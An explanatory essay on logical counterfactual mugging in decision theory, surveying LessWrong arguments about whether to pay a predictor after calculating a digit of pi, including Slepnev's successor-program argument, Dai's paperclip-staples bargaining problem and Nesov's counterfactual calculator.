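If Alice shows low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob says 1 whenever she hides a card, so she loses $1 on every high one. Her average loss is 50¢. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25¢ on every card. Hiding a low card is like paying the predictor, because she gives up 25¢ now for a policy that would have saved her 75¢ if the card had been high.

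In Demski's version for logical uncertainty, the card is dealt by a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting value. The card is therefore as much a mathematical fact as a digit of pi, though neither Alice nor Bob can predict it. If Alice sees a low card, a high one was mathematically impossible. But Bob doesn't know which card she has, so he can consider how she would play each one without supposing anything he knows to be false. The predictor in counterfactual mugging can't do this, because it already knows that the digit is odd when it asks what you would have done with an even one.

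Alice can gain by hiding the card only because Bob can't calculate the generator's output. If he could, he would know the card whatever she did.

In this game, Alice also can't use a policy that depends on catching a false report. She sees the card itself, and if she later ran the generator, its output would match the card in both of the cases that Bob considers. So her 25¢ loss doesn't come from a calculator giving the wrong answer in some impossible world, and she can't avoid it by checking the card more carefully.

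The person Demski was replying to agreed that Bob is always predicting something coherent, but thought that since Alice plays only once, she has no real reason to hide a low card unless Bob is a pretty powerful predictor. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to counterfactual mugging.

A discussion of *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* removes the difficulty by stipulation, though only for a physical coin. It replaces the two outcomes with two programs. In the first, the agent decides whether to give the predictor $10, and in the second, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100, depending on what the agent does in the first. The agent cares equally about the money it receives in both, so it pays, for a total of $90. Nothing here is counterfactual, because both programs are part of what the agent cares about. Another participant agreed, as long as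 caring equally is part of the problem description. With a digit of pi, an agent that has done the calculation might well ask why it should care about the program in which the arithmetic is wrong.

### Editing what a mind knows

The dispute over Nesov's surgery came up again in 2025. A forum participant said that we should obviously pay if the predictor looks at whether we would pay after it edits our knowledge of the digit and everything that follows from that knowledge. The participant thought the same if the predictor looks at what we would do if we "were told the wrong answer and didn't check it", and did not understand why anyone was confused. Editing everything that follows from the digit amounts to altered-fact prediction, while telling someone the wrong answer is a false report. The condition "didn't check it" matters because the two can differ widely for someone who does check, as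 the table shows.

Someone asked whether the participant could turn this into an algorithm. Editing knowledge in the way described requires a causal graph, a diagram of which parts of a mind influence which others. The questioner wanted to know whether there was a procedure for translating an arbitrary mind into such a graph, and whether anyone could try it on a simple mind, such as the early language model GPT-2. They suspected that no simple or unique method exists. If so, the right decision would depend on the details of the predictor's method. It might be worth looking for a way to trick the predictor, or rebuilding yourself into something it could interpret, depending on how the trouble compared with the prize. Dai had raised much the same objection to Nesov sixteen years earlier.

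The participant agreed that it depends on what the predictor is doing, but had not tried to formalise the idea. One rough approach was to treat an agent's beliefs about mathematics as an input to its decision procedure, like a report from an outside source. If told that a remote digit is odd, the agent would then know that it might be deciding what to do in a world that doesn't exist.

The participant also thought that the details might affect how much you should ignore. The predictor could make you remember pi as having always begun 3.15, or make everything that now convinces you that 2 + 2 = 4 convince you that 2 + 2 = 3. In a simpler case, the predictor offers 10^100 dollars if some very remote digit is even, provided that you would pay $1 if it were odd. It then looks up the digit in front of you and finds a 5. Here the participant would use everything learned before the predictor announces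 the digit, because the even and odd cases diverge at that point, and would pay the $1.

Another contributor doubted that anyone could make this precise, because a contradiction implies everything. The participant replied that an agent reasoning with something like logical induction might avoid this difficulty, since it could stop thinking before it reached a contradiction. The contributor still thought the problem could work, but with "an inevitable degree of subjectivity".

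## What is the case for paying even after you have calculated the answer?

The main argument for paying is about an AI that must write the program that will face the predictor in its place. It comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) attributes to Vladimir Slepnev. Under the decision theories favoured on LessWrong, an agent was supposed never to need to bind itself in advance, because it would always do whatever it would have bound itself to do. To find out what an agent would bind itself to do, Slepnev treated binding yourself as writing a successor program.

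### The successor argument

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. Committing yourself in advance is like writing a program that will act in your place.
2. The AI that writes the program cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi, and gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each. Its successor will be able to calculate the digit.
3. The successor affects the AI's winnings in only one way, by paying or refusing when the predictor asks.
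4. Writing a successor that pays is therefore worth the same as a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. The AI values this bet at $4,950 and would take it, so it writes a successor that pays.
6. An agent should decide as it would want its successor to decide. If it would refuse in the successor's place, it is not reflectively consistent, because it would want to replace itself with something that pays.

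It follows that you should pay even when the answer is as obvious to you as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this startling and asked whether it could be avoided. An agent that accepted this conclusion would have to keep its original logical prior forever and continue to care about what happens in cases it knows are arithmetically impossible.

### Why the successor can't just take the winning side

One commenter thought that the AI could get its money by writing a successor that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. This fails for the same reason as calculating first and then choosing a policy. The successor makes its only real decision when the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the AI wins only if it wrote a program that would have paid had the digit been even.

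This reasoning assumes altered-fact prediction, where the imagined calculation agrees with the imagined digit. Slepnev wrote that the AI only has to supply one bit, which is whether the successor pays if asked. Under false-report prediction it has to supply two, because the successor's answer can depend on whether its calculation agrees with the predictor. Paying only when the two disagree is worth $5,000 on average, so the AI would write a successor with that policy, and it would refuse every time the predictor really asks. So the successor argument only supports paying if the predictor changes the calculation along with the fact.

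According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, the problem with acting on the answer is that "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" ones. Under altered-fact prediction, an agent that expects to refuse to pay once it knows the digit is even would give up as much as $4,950 to stay ignorant.

### Are the odds fair?

The AI's $4,950 depends on giving "odd" and "even" equal chances. When Nesov introduced the logical version, someone objected that the predictor might have known the digit beforehand and could then reliably take your money. Nesov replied that the predictor isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on whether the digit is odd or even.

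That settles the matter by stipulation, but even a fairly suspicious AI should write a successor that pays. With these stakes, it should write a refusing successor only if it is more than about 99% sure that the digit is even.

Keeping the same odds forever is harder to defend. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT stands for "updateless decision theory") starts with a predictor that comes back a week after an ordinary counterfactual mugging and asks for money again on the same coin toss. An agent that still uses its original odds makes the same calculation and pays again. If the predictor came every week for a year, the agent would hand over $5,200 because of one toss, which it knew from the first visit that it had lost.

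The successor argument supports even this, as long as the AI expected all the visits when it wrote the program. But it doesn't show that an agent should keep its logical prior in every situation. Slepnev's AI knows exactly which problem its successor will face and answers one question about it. An agent that adopts an unchanging prior answers every such question in advance, including ones it has never thought of.

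### From a good plan to a good act

Suppose the AI is right to write a successor that pays. You are not writing a program, and you have already calculated that the digit is even. Why should you do what the AI would want its successor to do?

A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that ordinary expected-utility reasoning tells an agent to turn itself today, if offered the chance, into something that will pay tomorrow. An AI won't keep a way of deciding that it would rather replace, so the commenter thought that studying theories without reflective consistency was a waste of time. This is a good reason to expect that AIs able to rewrite themselves will end up paying, but it is less obviously a reason for you to pay if you never had that chance.

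A participant in the 2012 discussion made a similar distinction, saying that a fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer if we want decision theory to tell us what kind of AI to write, but that Dai's question of which decision theory to follow seemed much harder. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that LessWrong's theories are not really rivals to causal and evidential decision theory, and that "commitment theory" would be a better name for them. In one of its examples, a predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100, but would not have made the threat if it had expected you to refuse. Everyone agrees that you should commit to refusing beforehand if you can, but you could accept that and still pay once the threat has arrived.

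Philosophers have studied the same gap between plans and acts. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers the principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out. Schwarz found that an attractive form of causal decision theory violates this principle in a variant of Newcomb's problem, even for someone who revises their beliefs properly and knows that they will choose rationally at every step. If you accept that theory, you can agree that the AI should write a successor that pays and still think that you should refuse.

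Another reader asked in 2012 for a proof that doing what you would have committed to is always at least as good as any other strategy. There is no such proof, because a predictor might penalize you for following that strategy. A commenter on the original problem had already invented an example, a rival predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is p. Being a payer is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth p × $10,000, so being a payer is better only if p is below about 33%. This problem doesn't arise for Slepnev's AI, since it knows which predictor its successor will meet.

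Demski pointed out that wanting to rewrite yourself does not always mean you were deciding badly. If a predictor threatened everything you care about unless you became some other kind of agent, you would change, whatever decision theory you started with. He tentatively suggested that an agent is inconsistent if it regrets the decisions it will make after foreseeable changes in its beliefs that come from its normal operation. By this test, the weak AI has good reason to object to a successor that refuses to pay, because calculating a digit is part of a program's normal operation and the AI can foresee that the digit may come out even. The test does not support the same objection from an agent that already knew the answer when it fixed its policy.

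Even so, Demski told the blunt commenter that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case we would have to find another way to get what we wanted from it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, and studies several versions of updateless decision theory.

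Nesov wasn't sure the argument applied to people. He thought an AI acting on human preferences should pay. But human brains may stop valuing the other outcome once they learn it didn't happen, which would leave you with no earlier preference to act on. He had changed his mind a couple of times, and for now trusted the theory more than the brain.

Another argument for paying is that, when the predictor asks, you might be a simulation whose logic someone has altered. Dai made this argument, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* reports from memory that Scott Garrabrant made much the same one. But Garrabrant wanted you to follow a policy you would have endorsed ahead of time, rather than assign a probability to being in the simulation. His version therefore depends again on the disputed step from endorsing a plan to acting on it.

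### Could the coin have fallen the other way?

The successor argument works just as well for an ordinary coin, because an AI that writes its successor before the toss will want the successor to pay after tails. Some people would pay after tails but not after calculating an even digit, because they think the coin could have landed heads, whereas the digit could never have been odd.

Nesov answered that a deterministic coin couldn't have landed heads either. For it to land heads, the past or the laws of physics would have to be different, or the coin would have to do something physically impossible.

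One forum commenter took the last possibility literally. Suppose the predictor imagines the other result by giving the coin extra spin out of nowhere, and you are watching the coin closely. You could then pay only if you saw the extra spin. Real coins don't gain spin from nowhere, so you would never lose your $100, but the imagined you would pay and win you the prize. This is the same strategy as paying only when your calculator contradicts the predictor, and it also depends on how the predictor imagines the other case. The commenter advised paying if you can't tell whether you are in the imagined case.

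Nesov also suggested treating the digit's position as what varies. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to choose between the 10,000th digit of pi, which is even, and the 10,001st, which is odd. The coin picks the 10,000th, and the predictor asks you for $100. Calculating that digit will always give an even number, but the coin could have picked the 10,001st, and you can consider that case without imagining false arithmetic. If you would pay when the bet is on an ordinary coin toss, you should pay here too, even after you have calculated the digit.

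A participant in the 2012 discussion proposed a version in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to check for an odd digit or an even one. The participant would pay even when the result was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, if they could verify that the predictor had honestly tried to choose at random. These versions don't settle what to do when the predictor just picked the 10,000th digit. You could say that about half the digits it might have picked are odd, but you then have to decide whether its choice was enough like a coin toss.

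Other attempts to treat the two coins alike focus on what ignorance is like. Another participant in the same discussion thought that if a fact about the world were locked in a safe that opens once you solve a mathematical problem, not knowing the fact would feel exactly like not knowing the solution. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks whether recognising a logical fact is just another experience. If it is, seeing an even digit on a screen is like seeing a coin land tails, and you should respond to both the same way.

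The coin and the digit still differ in a way that Chris Leong described in a LessWrong post about the logical version. Before you see how a coin fell, you can describe two consistent worlds that fit everything you know, one with heads and one with tails. You can't do this for the digit, because you already know the definition of pi and it allows only one answer. You are missing information about the world in the coin's case, but with the digit you just haven't calculated enough to notice that the other answer is contradictory.

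This difference matters if you pay for the sake of a world that might have been real. The coin could have landed heads, at least as far as you knew, but the digit could never have been odd. The difference doesn't explain everything, because once you have seen tails, no world with heads fits what you know either. Leong also didn't think the difference changed the predictor's task, since the predictor can work out how you would respond to a given input with either kind of coin.

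### Paying whichever way it falls

So far, paying has benefited you only in a case that didn't happen. Leong and Slepnev independently thought of a problem in which paying benefits you in the case that did happen. In this *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which Leong wrote up in 2019, the predictor tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the opposite result.

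In 2020 Leong replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor tells you whether the digit is odd or even and asks for $100. You get $10,000 if you would have paid had it told you the opposite. Leong assumed that you couldn't calculate the digit yourself, which leaves four policies: always pay, never pay, pay only if told "odd", or pay only if told "even".

| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd |
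|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |

Always paying earns $9,900 for certain and never paying earns nothing, so always paying is better whatever the odds.

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the other player is you with a different observation. If we hold fixed what that other you would do, refusing leaves you $100 richer. One forum participant, discussing the version with a coin, therefore proposed that if you know the coin came up heads, you adopt the policy of refusing after heads and paying after tails, for a total of $10,000. But someone who waits for the result before choosing a policy would choose the reverse one after tails. They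 would therefore refuse in both cases, and the predictor would give them nothing.

Leong used the problem to argue against the principle that any fact you know before you decide must hold in every alternative you consider. This principle makes refusing look obvious in the ordinary mugging. Someone who follows it and knows the coin fell heads compares only worlds with heads. If they also treat their response to tails as independent of their response to heads, paying just costs them $100. They refuse, and would refuse after tails by the same reasoning, so they end up with nothing.

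A critic answered that you can keep the principle and still pay. You and your counterfactual self decide in nearly the same way, so if you pay, you can conclude that your counterfactual self would have paid too. That wins you $10,000 in the actual world, so you don't have to care about anyone in a world that isn't real. Demski similarly noted that evidential decision theorists would collect the $9,900 if they thought the two decisions were correlated strongly enough.

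Leong later accepted the critic's objection and suggested raising the request to $200 after tails. You would then face different choices in the two cases, so deciding consistently would no longer guarantee that you paid in both. Always paying would still leave you with at least $9,800. This change may not help much, because both sums are small compared with $10,000, and whatever persuades you to pay $100 will probably persuade you to pay $200.

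If you can calculate the digit, always paying may not be the best policy in the logical version. Paying only when your calculator contradicts the predictor earns $10,000 under false-report prediction, because you keep your $100, but it earns $0 under altered-fact prediction. Always paying earns $9,900 under both. Paying only when they disagree is therefore worth the risk only if you are more than 99% sure that the predictor uses false reports.

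Leong concluded that you should pay in this problem and hence in logical counterfactual mugging. Demski thought someone could pay here and still refuse in logical counterfactual mugging. He expected such a person to say that paying here is "guaranteed better even in this branch", which gives them no reason to care about other branches. Leong had already conceded that paying in the coin version doesn't commit you to paying in the mugging, but he thought it defeated the strongest objection to doing so.

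In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski called cases "all-upside" when the person deciding gets the benefit. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the benefit goes to other possible selves, whom the person deciding no longer believes in. Demski thought all-upside choices were much easier to justify under logical uncertainty, where it is unclear which prior is the real one. If you always pay in Leong's problem, you get $9,900 whatever probability you gave to an even digit. In the mugging, once you have calculated that the digit is even, paying is worthwhile only if you still give weight to the possibility that it was odd.

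## What is the case for acting on the answer and refusing to pay?

Suppose you have calculated that the digit is even, and the predictor asks for your $100. Paying could have helped you only if the digit were odd, and you know it never could have been. So you would be giving up $100 for a version of yourself whose situation is mathematically impossible.

Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, can tell you to make sacrifices for other versions of yourself that you have no reason to think exist. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* reports that some philosophers object to this. William MacAskill considers it a decisive objection to the theory, and Schwarz calls it "insane". The objection is harder to answer when the coin is logical, because you can prove that the other version of you doesn't exist.

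In 2009 a forum commenter made the objection more general, saying they did not care what happens in any mathematically possible structure other than the actual world. Someone replied that counterfactual mugging with a physical coin is already a reason to reject this as a general principle. If you expect to meet the predictor, you will want your future self to care about the case that didn't happen, because that makes you better off now. But they admitted that a mathematical coin was "trickier".

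Like the successor argument, this reply still has to show that an act is good because it follows from a good plan. It also doesn't rule out a narrower principle, on which you care about worlds where the coin landed heads but ignore worlds where arithmetic is false.

The original commenter found "I only care about the world I am in" hard to state precisely, because in a large enough universe many observers each think their own part is the real one, and nobody has enough data to say exactly which part they are in. But the alternative seemed to the commenter to mean being open to becoming "madmen who do bizarre things to themselves" for rewards in other universes.

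### What is there to care about?

Slepnev had suggested that an AI might need a logical prior that records how much its creator cares about various mathematical possibilities, just as an ordinary prior might record how much the creator cares about different kinds of physics. A participant in the 2012 discussion called this a "type error", a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. On this view, an agent can care about the abstract structures that mathematical statements describe, but caring about the statements themselves confuses a description with the thing it describes.

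You can care what happens in a universe with different physical laws, because it could contain people or other things you value. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, the statement "the millionth digit of pi is even" is a mistake about pi and doesn't describe another universe. You can give the statement a probability of one half while you don't know the answer, but once you calculate the digit, that probability no longer describes anything.

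A comment on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* uses this to argue for treating the two coins differently. You can learn which world you are in from an observation without learning which worlds exist, but a calculation can show that one of the worlds you were considering "doesn't exist and has zero value".

An updateless agent might have a list of two worlds, each with a weight of one half. When it sees a coin land tails, it learns which world it is in, but the list stays the same, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950. If it instead calculates that a digit is even, the odd world comes off the list, all the weight moves to the even world, and the same policy is worth −$100. An agent can therefore be updateless about everything it observes and still refuse to pay after a calculation.

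A participant in the 2012 discussion tentatively answered "don't pay up". The participant explained that updateless decision theory usually assumes a fixed collection of worlds and an agent with plenty of computing power. Working out a mathematical fact changes that collection, which the participant thought was rather like discovering that you were wrong about your values. The agent could then judge its strategy from its position before or after the change, and the participant didn't know how to balance the two.

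This argument depends on what you think about the physical coin. If the heads and tails worlds both exist, or if you care about any world you can describe consistently, you should respond differently to tails and to an even digit. But with Nesov's deterministic coin, the world where you win almost certainly doesn't exist either, so if you refuse to pay for the sake of a world that doesn't exist, you may have to refuse after tails too.

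An agent might also just care about worlds with different mathematics. One commenter thought that such an agent could sensibly make sacrifices for those worlds, but also said that their own comment felt "silly and wrong". The commenter could describe such a world only by fixing the result of some calculation, for instance by making 1 + 1 equal 5, and then somehow keeping this result from contradicting a proof that 3 − 1 = 2.

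### Paperclips and staples

The stakes are much higher in Wei Dai's bargaining problem, where a staples machine asks a paperclip machine to honour a swap that both would have wanted before they knew a digit of pi. You are the paperclip machine, and you are in control because the digit is odd. Your universe can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staples machine would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, so each machine gets control of the universe that is worse at making what it wants.

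The author calculated the averages below, giving odd and even a probability of one half each.

| Agreement | Digit odd, you have control | Digit even, rival has control | Your average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples | 5 × 10^9 paperclips | 5 × 10^9 staples |
| Each hands over control | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips | 5 × 10^19 paperclips | 5 × 10^19 staples |

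Before anyone knows the digit, the swap makes each machine's expected payoff ten billion times larger. If q is the probability that the digit is odd, you can expect (1 − q) × 10^20 paperclips from swapping and q × 10^10 from keeping control. You should want the swap unless you think the chance of an even digit is less than about one in ten billion.

The size of the numbers isn't essential. One commenter intuitively valued paperclips on a logarithmic scale when the uncertainty was logical, though they thought this odd and unjustified. Even if you score each outcome by its number of zeros, and count no paperclips as 0, swapping raises your average from 5 to 10.

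Once you know that the digit is odd, keeping control gives you 10^10 paperclips and handing it over gives you none. One reader couldn't see how a machine that values only paperclips could conclude that the staples machine should be in charge. The same objection applies to paying the predictor. Here the beneficiary is present and would get 10^20 staples, but that gives you no reason to hand over control, because you don't value staples.

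Even those who favoured the swap added a condition. One commenter would hand over control only if sure that the rival would do the same with their positions reversed. The commenter thought no human could persuade them, because they couldn't know that a human would decide the same way. Dai's problem resembles counterfactual mugging only if we assume the rival would reciprocate, because in counterfactual mugging the predictor's reward already depends on what you would do.

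Dai also saw a difficulty with refusing. If the staples machine is wrong, does it follow that you shouldn't agree to swap even before you know the digit?

### Knowledge that both sides share

A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* argued for refusing by changing what an updateless agent is supposed to forget. One problem with thinking of the agent's policy as a commitment made in the past is that there may have been no moment early enough to make it. Another is that the agent would have had to plan for every detail of what came later.

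The participant suggested that all the agents whose decisions need to fit together could instead coordinate in the present. They would choose a joint strategy using only what they all know, and then each apply it to their own information to find out what to do.

With a physical coin, one version of you sees heads and the other sees tails. This observation is the only thing they don't share, so they set it aside. They then choose a strategy for a fair coin, and they choose to pay. This gives the usual updateless answer without assuming that anyone made a commitment.

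A digit of pi is different because you and the staples machine can both calculate it. Your joint strategy can therefore take into account that the digit is odd. You control the only universe that counts, and the staples machine has nothing to offer you. The participant concluded that "you take the whole pie", and that you should also keep your money in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin.

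If this is right, the successor argument depends on the mistaken assumption that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to. The participant called that principle dangerous because agents who coordinate may use knowledge that wasn't available when they could have committed.

The participant also objected that a successor program could make its choice depend on the digit. Someone explained that the successor's only choice is whether to agree when asked, but the participant still thought it should choose "don't cooperate". Slepnev at first thought the objection defeated his argument, then decided it didn't.

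In counterfactual mugging, the same policy, "pay if asked", is worth $4,950 to the AI that writes the successor and −$100 to the successor when the predictor asks. Coordination was supposed to be how we choose between these values, but we can use it that way only if we already know whose knowledge has to match.

The staples machine in front of you agrees that the digit is odd. But the 10^20 paperclips would have come from a staples machine in control of the other universe. If that machine calculated the digit and the result matched its situation, it would find that the digit is even. Because you and that machine would have different answers, you would both have to set them aside, and you would want the swap again.

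### An argument that kept changing sides

Dai replied with a case in which you decide earlier. Suppose you learn the rules before you have enough computing power to find the digit, and you can replace yourself with an AI that will later hand over the universe. Replacing yourself gives you a one-half chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a one-half chance of 10^10. Dai asked which decision theory would refuse, if replacing yourself was wrong. Both versions of updateless decision theory he considered would end up giving control to the staples machine.

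The participant first suggested calculating the digit before deciding. They also doubted that replacing yourself would achieve anything if you could make the same decision later, though they thought it might help if you would be short of computing power later or had to convince other players who couldn't follow your more complicated reasoning. Dai explained that you would have enough computing power later, but not when you had to choose.

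This left the participant unsure what to do. They described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma between a winner and a loser. If neither machine knows which it is, both do better by agreeing to cooperate. Once they find out, the winner can choose only between nothing and 10^10, and the loser gets nothing and has nothing to bargain with. Learning the digit makes the problem worse on average, whatever the digit is, and the participant felt there should be some way to keep the chance of getting the 10^20.

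They considered counting four agents instead of two: a possible winner and loser, and an impossible winner and loser. The impossible pair might know that they were impossible, but they could still reason. All four would then have to set aside the digit, because they disagree about it, and the case for swapping would return. So the shared-knowledge argument supports refusing only if you leave out the impossible pair, and whether to leave them out was the original question.

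Dai said that he, like the participant, was confused. Both noticed that the problem resembled another one, in which an agent does worse because it takes too much information into account. Dai thought the right answer was clearer in that problem.

The participant later changed their mind back and gave a new explanation of why refusing isn't strange. The 10^20 can only go from the winner to the loser. A winner who doesn't know that it has won might cooperate, because it could turn out to be the loser. A winner who does know has no reason to give the prize away, because it can't be the one to receive it. Working out the digit therefore makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so the loser's prize shrinks. The participant then added an edit: "Nope, I changed my mind back."

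The explanation correctly identifies who has leverage once both machines know the digit. But before they know it, each machine would expect to lose almost 5 × 10^19 of whatever it wants if they both learn the digit and act on it. They have a good reason to make the deal binding before they learn the digit, because they know that it will otherwise fall through, and why.

### Is refusing inconsistent?

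In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) makes the familiar complaint that causal and evidential decision theory are dynamically unstable. A commenter pointed out that an agent using *sophisticated choice*, the standard philosophical theory of decisions over time, also refuses to pay but is dynamically consistent. Such an agent works out what it will later be willing to do and plans around that. If it can't bind itself, it predicts that it will refuse after losing the toss, so it never plans to pay and it carries out every plan it makes.

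Dai answered that such an agent still doesn't seem to endorse itself, because before it learns how the coin landed, it would change itself into an agent that pays if it could. The commenter agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself in this way but didn't think that was settled.

Soto called a theory stable if an agent following it doesn't need commitments, because the agent always acts as it would if it could commit itself. The commenter found this "a bit question-begging" and asked whether instability was really a problem. Someone who refuses to pay can admit that they need commitments, as two honest companies might need a contract if one has to deliver before the other pays. Needing a contract can be expensive, but it doesn't mean either company is making a mistake.

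### Learn from the calculation, and commit in advance

Another commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* thought the natural place to draw the line was for an agent to be updateless about what it observes but to act on whatever it calculates. The commenter was "horrified by the mess" that comes from being updateless about logic, and accepted that such an agent would do badly in a world with many logical counterfactual muggings. If the agent saw such a problem coming, it could commit itself in advance, for example by making another agent to act for it.

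This agent pays after a physical coin lands tails, and it calculates the digit before an ordinary bet. If it expects a logical mugging, it first binds itself to pay and then calculates the digit, which earns it an average of $4,950 minus the cost of the commitment. The order matters because if it calculates first and finds an even digit, it will see the commitment as a certain loss of $100 and won't make it.

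The commenter drew the line here mainly because doing so never discourages an agent from thinking clearly. They hoped this would also limit *commitment races*, in which each side rushes to bind itself before thinking things through, in order to make the others give way.

But the logical mugging can discourage this agent from calculating the digit. Until it does, the predictor's announcement that the digit is even is only an observation, so the agent is still willing to pay. Calculating would make it refuse, so under altered-fact prediction it has a reason to stay ignorant unless it can bind itself first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, said in the same thread that fully updateless agents should never need to do this, since they respond to new information as their past selves would have wanted.

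Soto also doubted that a sharp line separates calculating from observing. The commenter saw no problem, and proposed that an agent should act on any calculation it performs internally. This rule is clear enough for a program with a separate channel for its observations, but less clear for a person who reads an even digit off a screen. If reading the screen is an observation, this person should pay, while someone who worked out the same digit in their head should refuse, although both are equally sure of the answer.

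They also disagreed about how often an agent would need to commit itself. The commenter couldn't see why logical muggings would be common. Soto thought the exact problem would be rare but that bargaining might produce equivalent problems. The commenter asked for an example.

Dai offered a possible example in 2012. Two people are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They could settle now on a weighted average of what they each want, but the weights may look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each of them. Or they could give it both sets of goals and let it choose the weights later with a bargaining formula. Waiting lets them use what the AI works out, but by then one of them may have no reason to accept a deal that both would have welcomed at the start. One participant in the discussion compared this to a person with conflicting desires,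 and suggested keeping the desires separate until the person knows more. Another agreed that this was the safe default when it has little downside, because it preserves information you might need.

An agent that commits early has the opposite problem. Soto pointed out that it may choose its commitment badly because it hasn't yet thought much about anything. It can't just think for longer, because that may include the calculation that would make it refuse to pay. The commenter replied that they had never meant commitments to be a complete solution and were willing to lose some value. They compared their agent to one that follows evidential decision theory and uses outside commitments to cope with some versions of Newcomb's problem.

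The agent's loss depends on how often it can commit to paying before it calculates the digit. Suppose it can do so in a fraction f of its logical muggings and has already calculated the digit in the others. Judged from before the calculations, it averages f × $4,950 per mugging, while an agent that always pays averages $4,950. If it never gets the chance to commit, it averages nothing. In Dai's problem, you wake up already in control and your internal calculator confirms that the digit is odd. If you and your rival are both agents of this kind, you keep your 10^10 paperclips, and the swap that was worth 5 × 10^19 on average never happens.

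One participant in the 2012 thread thought that finding yourself refusing wasn't necessarily bad news. It probably means that your designers took a bad gamble by leaving you free to refuse, then "lucked out more than they deserved" when the digit turned out in your favor. The participant thought you should still want to do better than they did, by changing yourself and any successors to cooperate in future cases. For an agent that learns from its calculations, those are cases that depend on digits it hasn't calculated yet.

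## Does a calculator's answer hold in the case that did not happen?

Someone who calculates an even digit and refuses to pay is applying that result to the case where the digit was supposed to be odd. In 2011 Nesov posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, Counterfactual Calculation, that isolates this step. Nobody asks you for money in it, and your only evidence is an unreliable calculator.

You are taking a test, and one question asks whether a formula Q comes out even or odd. Q is too complicated to work out by hand, and you have no reason to favour either answer. You have an old calculator that gets the parity right 99% of the time. Its errors are random, so it could get the same formula right one time and wrong another. You type in Q, the calculator displays "even", and you write "even" on your test sheet.

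The predictor then asks you to consider the case in which the same calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, displayed "odd". It will fill in the test sheet in that case with whatever answer you choose. If you want that sheet to be correct too, should you tell the predictor to write "even" or "odd"?

### Three ways to do the sum

The simplest answer is "even", because you are 99% sure that Q is even and the other case involves the same Q. If the calculator displayed "odd" in that case, it probably made a mistake, which you can now correct. One reader found this easy and asked what they were missing.

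Another reader pointed out that your choice affects more cases if Q is odd than if it is even. Imagine 100 typical runs of the calculator on Q. If Q is even, one run displays "odd", so you are filling in one sheet. If Q is odd, 99 runs display "odd", and you are filling in 99 sheets. Multiplying your present confidence by the share of sheets affected gives

"even": 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

"odd": 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099,

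which is a tie. The reader broke the tie by being risk-averse. If you choose "odd", every sheet matches its display, so one sheet in 100 is wrong. If you choose "even", there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. The reader preferred "odd".

An updateless agent judges the choice from before the calculator displayed anything, when Q was as likely to be odd as even. The sum is then

"even": 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

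"odd": 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495,

so "odd" is 99 times as likely to be the correct answer on a sheet where the display was "odd". This agent writes "even" on its own sheet and "odd" on the other, although both sheets ask about the same formula. It sounds like a contradiction, but "odd" is what your counterpart would have written without your help. Each sheet then follows its own calculator, and the calculator is usually right.

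The first two calculations start from your present 99% confidence, while the third starts from one half because it doesn't use the "even" on your display as evidence about Q in the other case. Only the second and third include how often an "odd" display would occur.

### Is the parity the same in both cases?

Much of the argument in the comments was about whether an updateless agent implicitly lets Q change. One commenter insisted that it must not. Nesov had said that the formula was the same in both cases, so its parity had to be the same too. Exactly one of the two calculators is therefore right, yours if Q is even and your counterpart's if Q is odd.

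The commenter's opponent agreed that Q's parity was the same in both cases. In the opponent's example, the physicist Enrico Fermi and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the parity long ago and locked the answer in a safe, and nothing that happens to your calculator can change it. If you see "even" and tell the predictor to write "even" in the "odd" case, then your counterpart, who sees "odd" and reasons the same way, will tell it to write "odd" in the "even" case. The opponent thought that each of you would get the other's sheet wrong, and asked where the contradiction came from.

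If the parity is the same in both cases, the two people can't both be wrong. If the safe contains "even", the person who saw "even" chooses correctly for the other sheet, and the person who saw "odd" chooses wrongly. The correct choice fixes the one sheet in 100 that would have been wrong, but the wrong choice makes the other 99 wrong. If the predictor followed both instructions, 1% of the sheets would be correct, compared with 99% if neither person had changed the other's sheet. The result is the same if the safe contains "odd".

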